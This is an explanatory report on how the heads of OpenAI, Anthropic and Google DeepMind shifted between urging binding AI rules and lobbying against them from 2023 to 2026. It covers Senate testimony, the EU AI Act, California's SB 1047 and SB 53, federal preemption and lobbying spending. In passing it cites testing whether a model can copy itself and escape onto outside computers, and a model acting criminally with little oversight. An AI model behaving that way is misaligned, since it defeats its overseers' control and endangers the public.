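# How frontier AI lab leaders moved from calling for regulation to lobbying against it, and to calling for it again

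## What lab leaders asked for in 2023

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, the heads of three of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have played a large part in the debate over how governments should regulate AI. All three warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Altman and Amodei asked the US Senate for binding rules. Over the next two years, OpenAI opposed California's main AI safety bill and sought relief from state laws, while Anthropic took a different course. In 2026, the leaders called for binding rules again, while lobbying and election spending reached record levels.

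The labs were rivals with overlapping backers. OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 and became widely known when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary and capped its investors' returns. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI. Amodei had worked there before he co-founded Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, which is a company whose charter adds a public purpose to the pursuit of profit. Google owned DeepMind, the lab that Hassabis ran, and held a stake in Anthropic. In July 2023, a senator asked Amodei about reports that Google had paid $300 million for at least a tenth of Anthropic, and he agreed that the figures sounded broadly correct, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-108*.

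In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can regulate AI companies. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a subject at all. This is called federal preemption. Preempting state AI laws would take an act of Congress, and in 2023 Congress had passed no general AI law. California was therefore free to take up its own bill the following year, SB 1047, on safety measures for very expensive models. Preemption came up only in passing when Altman testified in May 2023, when Senator Marsha Blackburn regretted that Congress had never enacted it for online privacy. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, anticipated part of the later argument over preemption. While arguing for global rules, he said that if Missouri and California set different ones, companies might have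 to train a separate model for each.

### Altman's testimony of 16 May 2023

Altman testified before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Marcus. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

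Altman made his most specific request when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would enact (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). First, Altman said, he would create a federal agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licenses and enforce safety standards. Second, those standards would require a model to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before its developer could deploy it, such as a test of whether the model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Third, he would require audits by independent experts, so that neither the company nor the agency alone would judge whether a model met the standards.

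Licensing here means that a developer may build or release a model only with a government permit, which the government can withdraw. In his opening statement at the hearing, Altman said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. Marcus then proposed a cabinet-level AI organization. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI models to nuclear power plants and proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licenses, and Altman immediately agreed with him. When Kennedy later asked his question, Altman put such an agency first on his list.

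Altman's written testimony was also softer. In it, he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", along with incentives for companies to comply. The "or" matters because the government can refuse a license, while registering a model means telling the government what the company is doing. In the same passage he asked for internal and external testing before release, publication of the results, and a process in which many kinds of experts would keep the standards up to date. He did not propose a new agency there or mention revoking licenses.

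IBM wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. It thought existing regulators could handle most of this regulation, and Montgomery wanted neither a new agency nor a general license. Under IBM's approach, a company that screens job applicants with AI would have legal duties because of that use, whereas Altman's approach would require the developer of a sufficiently capable model to get a license regardless of how the model was later used.

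Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman to define the threshold. Altman said the easiest way would be to set it by the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though regulators would have to lower it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define it by what a model can do, and gave offhand examples such as influencing a person's behavior or beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents. Startups, open-source developers and individual researchers below the threshold would face lighter rules.

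Altman qualified his licensing proposal in an answer to Senator Mazie Hirono. He said it was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, not for what models could do at the time. He said he did not know how long reaching AGI might take. So he was not offering to put GPT-4, the model OpenAI was then selling, under license. This does not fit perfectly with what he had told Senator Josh Hawley earlier in the hearing, that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. A licensing threshold based on persuasion might well have covered models that already existed.

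Durbin asked what use an American agency would be against AI from abroad. Altman answered that the United States should act first but that something global would have to follow. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. He thought the idea was more workable than it sounded because training a frontier model takes scarce chips, and the U.S. government has some power over their supply chain.

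Altman was less receptive to a pause. Hawley raised an open letter, which Marcus had signed, calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman replied that audits and safety standards mattered more than a "calendar-clock pause", and that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. But he expected that developers would one day find something they did not understand and would need to stop.

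### The suspicion that licensing would protect incumbents

A large company can bear the cost of a permit more easily than a small one, so its motives are open to question when it asks for licensing. The general worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry or its largest firms shape the rules for their own benefit. Several people raised this worry in 2023. Marcus warned the subcommittee that Congress might only appear to act, while the burden of the rules would "keep out the little players". Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, wanted Congress to keep in mind that rules can help big companies get bigger.

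Altman never directly answered the charge of regulatory capture. Just before Marcus raised it, Altman had listed as a danger any burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he said, and on Google and the few others in the lead. When Hawley brought up captured agencies, he went straight on to ask why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies. Altman replied to that question, saying he thought people could already sue and would welcome clearer law. He came closest to answering the charge when Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of power in a few firms. Altman conceded that few companies would be able to train frontier models, saw some advantage in having fewer of them to watch, and called for "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". He also pointed to the many businesses that build products on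 top of OpenAI's models.

This deals with only part of the worry. A threshold spares companies that stay below it, but a startup that hoped to catch up with OpenAI would have to cross it and then meet standards that OpenAI had probably helped to write. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models are its customers rather than its competitors. When Kennedy asked for the details of the tests and for people qualified to run the agency, Altman offered to send him both. This wasn't improper, since Kennedy had asked, but it illustrates how a regulator can come to depend on the companies it regulates without anyone having planned it. Blumenthal feared that an agency without scientific expertise would be helpless, because the companies' scientists would "run circles around" it.

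Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it, and Marcus vouched at the hearing for his sincerity about the risks. Marcus (2025) withdrew that endorsement in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, objecting that Altman had not disclosed an indirect stake held through Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he used to run. This is an opinion piece by someone who feels misled, and the stake, if Marcus is right about it, bears more on Altman's candor than on the merits of licensing. Critics repeated the charge of regulatory capture in 2026.

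### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's testimony, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the statement. So did some of their senior colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei. Signers outside the labs included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

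The sentence ranks a danger but doesn't call for an agency, license, test or moratorium. A person could sign it in good faith and still oppose every AI bill. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for guardrails, new institutions and an effort on the scale of nuclear arms cooperation, but the signers had put their names only to the sentence. Their signatures alone therefore don't show that a lab leader who opposed a particular law was being inconsistent.

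That is especially true of Hassabis. Altman and Amodei each gave the Senate a list of measures in addition to signing, but Hassabis did not testify at either hearing. His signature is good evidence of how seriously he took the risk, but it doesn't show which laws he would have accepted.

### Amodei's testimony of 25 July 2023

Amodei testified before the same subcommittee in July. Altman had spoken about AI going wrong in fairly general terms, but Amodei concentrated on one danger, biological attacks. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could help someone carry one out. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) reported that current systems could supply some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from the pace of progress, he saw a substantial risk that systems would be able to supply all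 the missing steps within two to three years.

He recommended that the government secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, and hold developers such as Anthropic to strict cybersecurity standards. He also wanted it to set up a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models. Finally, he recommended that it pay for research into measurement, because nobody yet knew how to find all of a model's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely.

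Amodei's second recommendation was his strictest. He wanted models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release, with checks at regular points in training so that developers could catch a dangerous capability early. Tests for misuse in biology, cyberattacks and radiological weapons would come first. In his spoken statement he added that outside parties and government national security experts should carry out some of the tests. Four days earlier, the White House had announced that seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had voluntarily committed to testing of this kind. Amodei asked Congress to make the testing mandatory for all models and to set a standard that each had to meet before deployment.

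Amodei did not use the word "license" in his written recommendations, although Bengio, who testified beside him, asked for licenses outright. In practice, Amodei's proposal was closer to Altman's than the wording suggests. If a company may not release a model until it has passed a government-mandated test, it needs permission for that model, much as a manufacturer needs certification for a new aircraft. Amodei did not propose a permit for the developer itself, which an agency could revoke to shut down its work. He also did not ask for a new agency, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) oversee the process. NIST specializes in measurement and is not a regulator, so Congress would still have had to decide who would enforce the test results.

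Amodei was more open than Altman had been about the downsides of regulation. He wrote that rigorous standards might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary, though he hoped companies would compete to meet the standards instead. He also acknowledged a weakness in his plan, telling Blumenthal that the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp" if regulators could not measure the risks.

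### OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act

Blumenthal closed the May hearing by describing industries that tell Congress they favor rules, "but not those rules". He said he sensed something more genuine in the witnesses. Five weeks later, on 20 June 2023, the Time correspondent Billy Perrigo published documents he had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. His article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), described how OpenAI had tried to narrow the AI Act, then the most comprehensive AI law being prepared anywhere.

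Under the draft Act, a system's legal burden depended on its risk category. Providers of "high risk" systems faced strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent them a seven-page white paper. It wanted several changes:

- The Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, as high risk by default.
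- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have put a system in the high-risk category if it generated text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. OpenAI considered it enough to label such content and tell users they were dealing with an AI.
- Providers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.
- Some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to review, should fall outside the high-risk category.

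OpenAI got much of what it had asked for. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023, before the final round of negotiations, no longer described general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It also dropped the amendment on content that seems human-made. Providers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large quantities of data, would have a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. It is hard to say how far OpenAI caused these changes, because Microsoft and Google had also been lobbying to lighten the burden on large providers.

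OpenAI responded that European policymakers had asked for its views, that it had commented on the draft as it then stood, and that both the Act and the technology had since changed a great deal. A spokesperson said the company supported the EU's aim of safe AI and had backed the separate category for foundation models. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures the legal minimum.

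OpenAI sent the white paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman spoke to the Senate, so it was not taking opposite positions in Brussels and Washington at the same time. But Altman himself criticized the EU AI Act in May 2023, the month of his testimony. He told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of it and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon retreated, saying that the company had no plans to leave and meant to cooperate.

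A person can consistently believe that future models will be dangerous enough to need a license and that GPT-3 was not dangerous enough for the high-risk list. But the arguments are in tension over whether to judge a model by its uses or its capabilities. In Brussels, OpenAI had maintained that GPT-3 was not high risk in itself, only in some of its uses, which is close to what Montgomery told the Senate on IBM's behalf. In Washington, Altman wanted a model's capabilities to decide whether it needed a license, and he exempted the models that OpenAI already had on the market.

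## Opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill addressing the kinds of catastrophe that Altman and Amodei had described to the US Senate. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Wiener amended it heavily in August after AI companies criticized it, and both houses passed the new version at the end of the month. OpenAI opposed the bill in its last weeks, while Anthropic negotiated over it and ended up cautiously in favor.

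### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the threshold for operations, but the $100 million threshold would rise only with inflation.

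The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down. A shutdown would have covered training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for dangers and when it would shut the model down. It would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the full one to the state's attorney general on request.

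The bill required the developer to assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm, and barred it from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of doing so. From 2026, the developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. It would also have to report any safety incident within 72 hours, and it could not punish employees who took concerns to the attorney general.

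The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to stop before anyone was harmed.

The bill did not require developers to get a license. They would judge for themselves whether a model's risk was unreasonable, and could send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance up to 30 days after releasing the model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's auditing rules and safety guidance, but could not grant or revoke permits.

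### Kwon's letter and Wiener's reply

On 21 August, a week before the final votes, OpenAI (2024) formally opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon argued mainly that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models.

His main reason was national security. The bill's safety protocols dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the people who understand these work mostly in federal defense, intelligence and scientific agencies. Kwon argued that states would spread this small pool of experts too thin if they tried to hire from it. SB 1047 would not have needed many state experts, though the shortage was real, because developers would design the tests and private auditors would check compliance. The state's guidance would have to be consistent with that of NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body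 that Kwon wanted Congress to support. Wiener replied that making companies test their models would strengthen national security, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

Kwon also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation and weaken American influence over global standards. Following different rules in different states is costly for companies, but SB 1047 had a clause stating that it would not apply where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it with a national rule at any time. Kwon was also willing to let states legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, where conflicting rules would burden many more companies than a law about $100 million models. He therefore needed the national security argument, in addition to the patchwork argument, to justify keeping states out of frontier safety in particular.

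He also warned that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who thought companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the warning about companies leaving a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company that served Californians, wherever it was based. In remarks quoted in LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, he told startup founders that he had heard the same prediction before California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that the companies had stayed.

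This is a good answer to the claim that companies would move, but not to the claim that they would withhold models. Lofgren's letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, cited a report that Meta would not release one of its Llama models in the European Union. A company could do the same in California if it was willing to lose its customers there.

Kwon said OpenAI supported three federal bills. The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) would give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to computing power and other research resources, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would address workforce training. As Kwon described them, none of the three would require developers to test models, submit to audits or obtain licenses. He also praised President Biden's executive order on AI and the voluntary commitments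 OpenAI had made to the White House. He suggested that, besides addressing hiring and deepfakes, states could help build data centers and power plants.

Wiener replied the same day, saying that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill". This was nearly true, though Kwon did object to the attorney general's enforcement role and the creation of the Board of Frontier Models, arguing that such work belonged to federal agencies. He did not object to the bill's requirements for developers, including the protocols, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the 72-hour deadline. Most of his objections would not have applied to a federal law with the same text.

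In another part of his reply, Wiener overstated what OpenAI had conceded. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), he said OpenAI had acknowledged that the bill's core provisions were "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had written only that OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", above all the aim of developing frontier AI safely.

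### Anthropic's negotiation and Google's objections

Anthropic was also critical at first. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. The most important changes concerned enforcement. The July version allowed the state to sue a company for large penalties over an inadequate safety protocol even if no harm had occurred, and it created a Frontier Model Division to help define what was adequate. Anthropic wanted to abolish the division and let companies decide what their protocols contained. The state would act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.

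In return, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if defects in its protocol had contributed to it. Anthropic contrasted AI developers with laptop manufacturers, which can't reasonably stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack. AI developers can train their models to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought they should have a duty to try.

Lawmakers accepted much of what Anthropic asked for. They removed the Frontier Model Division, narrowed the state's power to enforce the law before harm occurred, and made the quality of a company's safety protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. They kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days, and the rules requiring cloud providers to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

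Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day as Kwon. He called the new version "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", and said in Anthropic's letter (2024) that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. He still worried that the audit rules were ambiguous and that the attorney general could seek court orders too freely. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. On Kwon's central point, he agreed that national security risks might in theory be best handled by the federal government, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

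Anthropic was more constructive than OpenAI, but it too asked for less than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had in 2023, when he wanted a government standard that models had to meet before deployment. In 2024, Anthropic wanted California to let companies decide what their safety protocols contained. It said that it had found many ambiguities in its own voluntary framework when first applying it to a product, and that fixed rules might lock in bad practices. Amodei thought stricter rules might make sense in two or three years. These are defensible reasons for waiting, and he had warned in 2023 that the science of measuring risks was immature. But the approach also suits developers, since each company would write the standard that the state later held it to.

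Google's position is less well documented. LAist quoted a Google letter claiming that California would be one of the least favorable places in the world to build and release AI if the bill passed. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributed a similar warning to Meta, but also said that Google had written to Wiener with concerns. Either way, the letter stated Google's corporate policy, not Hassabis's personal views.

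### The charge of inconsistency

On 22 August, two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they argued that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Both had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely, so they were hardly neutral.

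In 2023, Altman asked the Senate for licenses, mandatory tests and independent audits, although his written testimony was softer than his spoken answers.

The argument also depends on SB 1047 having demanded less than Altman had. It plainly did on licensing. It also demanded less on testing, because Altman wanted models to pass tests set by a regulator, while the bill let developers design their own. The audits were roughly comparable. The bill did go beyond Altman's list by protecting whistleblowers and setting financial penalties. But Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required, in its voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international AI summit in Seoul. The main change was that California could enforce those promises.

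OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter from Kwon with "OPPOSE" in the subject line. Saunders and Kokotajlo attributed that opposition to Altman personally. This is a natural inference about a chief executive, but Kwon signed the letter.

The argument's weakest step is the assumption that anyone who wants a strict rule should also accept a milder one. A person might want federal licensing and still think a state is the wrong regulator, which was essentially OpenAI's defense. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position" and referred the outlet to Kwon's letter. Altman had made his proposals to Congress and asked for a federal agency, so OpenAI could oppose a California law without contradicting him.

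Kwon's letter weakens this defense. If OpenAI objected only to regulation by a state, the letter was an obvious place to repeat Altman's request for federal licenses and mandatory tests, but Kwon mentioned neither. He endorsed federal bills that, by his own description, imposed no such duties, and pointed to commitments that OpenAI was free to abandon. Saunders and Kokotajlo also thought it unrealistic to wait for Congress, which could later override California's law by passing its own.

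SB 1047 was about future systems. An analysis for the California State Assembly described its targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Kwon therefore would not have helped his case much by arguing that Altman had wanted licenses only for future systems approaching AGI, and he did not make that argument. The bill might have applied sooner than Altman's license, because a model could cost $100 million to train and still fall well short of AGI. But it also imposed lighter duties, and Altman himself had called computing power the easiest way to set a threshold.

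Saunders and Kokotajlo's charge is strongest in a narrower form. OpenAI was entitled to prefer federal rules, but the federal measures it backed in August 2024 no longer included the binding ones Altman had asked for 15 months earlier.

Some of the labs' staff publicly disagreed with their employers. On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks". The total combines four companies and includes former employees, so it doesn't show how common this view was inside any one lab.

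### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, objecting mainly to how it chose which models to regulate (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

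The first objection was a fair reading of the bill, because the state could not lower the $100 million threshold to reach cheaper models. But it would have applied equally to a federal license based on computing power. Newsom preferred to judge an AI system by its use, a position closer to IBM's 2023 Senate testimony and OpenAI's earlier lobbying in Brussels than to Altman's testimony.

Newsom also did not accept Kwon's argument that frontier AI safety should be left to the federal government. He said he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence. OpenAI got the veto it wanted, but California could still try again to regulate frontier AI. The following year, the company asked the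 federal government for relief from state bills of this kind.

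## Federal preemption and the growth of lobbying from 2025

OpenAI made its request on 13 March 2025, in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January, so one of the federal measures that Kwon had praised the year before no longer existed.

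### OpenAI's proposal to the White House

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed that AI companies could keep the federal government informed about their models' risks and capabilities on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and have models tested at secure federal sites. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, and give companies a single "front door" to the national security agencies. In return, participating companies would receive classified intelligence about threats, easier access to government contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier.

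In a footnote, Lehane acknowledged that preemption would require an act of Congress. The White House could therefore set up the voluntary partnership, but it could not grant preemption, the most valuable thing companies were to get in return.

Lehane justified preemption partly by citing the number of state bills since the start of the year, "781 and counting." This figure covered AI-related bills of every kind, and most bills introduced in state legislatures never pass. Lehane sought relief from all 781 in one paragraph, but in another he limited preemption to rules on frontier model security, which would have left laws on subjects such as deepfakes or hiring in place.

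His other main argument was that state laws would help China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model showed the American lead was narrowing. The enforcement argument has some merit, but it applies to almost any domestic regulation. A federal license, for example, would also bind OpenAI more tightly than DeepSeek. In 2023, Altman had responded to the same worry about China by saying that the United States should regulate first.

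| Subject | Altman to the Senate, May 2023 | OpenAI to the White House, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A federal license for models above a capability threshold, which an agency could revoke | No license; companies choose whether to take part |
| Testing | Models must pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment | Federal testing facilities for companies that want them |
| Standards | An agency enforces safety standards | The government coordinates technical standards |
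| Audits | Independent experts check compliance | None in the proposed framework |
| Federal body | A new licensing agency | A "front door" overseen by the Commerce Department |
| Lawsuits | Altman would welcome clearer law on suing AI companies | Liability protection for participating companies |
| State laws | No request for preemption | Preemption of state rules on frontier model security |
| Other countries | An international body modeled on the nuclear inspectorate | Export controls and competition with China |

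Kwon had already left out licenses and mandatory tests in August 2024. Lehane went further by asking for legal protection in exchange for voluntary cooperation. He also wrote that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they don't. But his proposal gave the government no power to delay a release or penalize a developer, and it would have shielded participants from state liability rules that might have held them accountable.

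Google also asked OSTP for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. It argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by others, since they often can't see how customers use their models. Anthropic, which sent its submission a week before OpenAI, urged the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, build up its ability to test models for national security risks, and tighten export controls on chips. It did not ask for relief from state laws. But it put more emphasis on the government being able to test models than on requiring companies to pass the tests, so its proposals were also milder than what Amodei had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

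### Altman's testimony of 8 May 2025

Altman took a similar line to Lehane's submission for OpenAI when he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, favored light regulation. When Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also said it was hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of state rules, and he supported a single, light-touch federal framework.

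Altman's opposition to prior approval is the clearest break with his 2023 testimony, because the license he proposed then was a form of prior approval. However, he was answering a question from Cruz that described a European approach in unflattering terms. Altman had also meant the license only for models approaching AGI, so he could oppose prior approval for the models of 2025 without contradicting himself.

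That second defense grows weaker as models improve. In March, Lehane had told the White House that the American AI sector was approaching AGI. If he was right, the models Altman had wanted to license were getting closer, which by Altman's own reasoning strengthened the case for licensing. Altman could have told Cruz that he still wanted a licensing system for those models.

### The moratorium and SB 53

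Later in May, the House of Representatives passed a tax-and-spending bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. OpenAI and Google pushed for this moratorium and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The moratorium was broader than Lehane's proposal. It would have covered many state AI laws unrelated to frontier safety, and it would not have required companies to share anything with the federal government in return.

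Amodei argued against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the New York Times in June. He called it too blunt, given how fast AI was changing, and proposed a federal standard requiring developers to publish how they test their models and manage the risks. He thought this standard could replace state laws once Congress adopted it. He objected to overriding state laws before a federal rule existed, not to preemption itself. He had similarly told Newsom the year before that he doubted Congress would act in time.

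The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. The margin suggests that the provision had few committed defenders in the Senate by the end, although the Washington Examiner attributed Anthropic's legislative successes partly to its expensive lobbyists.

California then passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 but said it would have preferred a federal law. OpenAI did not endorse it. In August, Lehane had asked Newsom to treat companies as meeting California's requirements if they had made comparable commitments to the federal government or under the European Union's code of practice for AI. This would have left room for state rules while letting OpenAI satisfy them through its agreements elsewhere. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Legis1, a service that tracks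 lobbying, describes Anthropic's support for state safety laws as rare in the industry.

Anthropic's position revived the charge of regulatory capture that Altman had faced in 2023. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. SB 53 is a weak example of a law that hurts startups, because its main duties fall on large developers such as Anthropic.

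### Where preemption stood in December 2026

After the moratorium failed, Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* noted that a federal standard would outlast the administration only if Congress acted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

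OpenAI has had more success with the voluntary half of its 2025 proposal. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order letting companies give the government their models for up to 30 days before release to evaluate cybersecurity risks. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, reports that OpenAI backed the order and worked on it with the White House. The order resembles the partnership Lehane had described, but it does not include preemption.

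Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined preemption with binding duties. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This was a more balanced trade than the 2025 moratorium, since the labs would have accepted outside scrutiny in exchange for relief from state laws on AI development. But House Democrats rejected it within hours, labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze, and a safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about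 the dangers of advanced AI.

In early December 2026, Congress still had not preempted state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the Democratic gains in November's midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thought the gains might lead to a federal standard.

### Federal lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic

Preemption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI that year. OpenAI and Anthropic had barely begun to lobby two years earlier.

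Organizations that employ lobbyists must disclose each quarter how much they spent lobbying the federal government and on which subjects. The table uses the companies' own disclosures where possible.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $210,000 to $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025, first quarter | $560,000 | $360,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | $620,000 | $920,000 |
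| 2025, third quarter | $920,000 | $1.01 million |
| 2025, fourth quarter | $890,000 | $840,000 |
| **2025, full year** | **$2.99 million** | **$3.13 million** |
| 2026, first quarter | $1.02 million | $1.56 million |
| 2026, second quarter | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |
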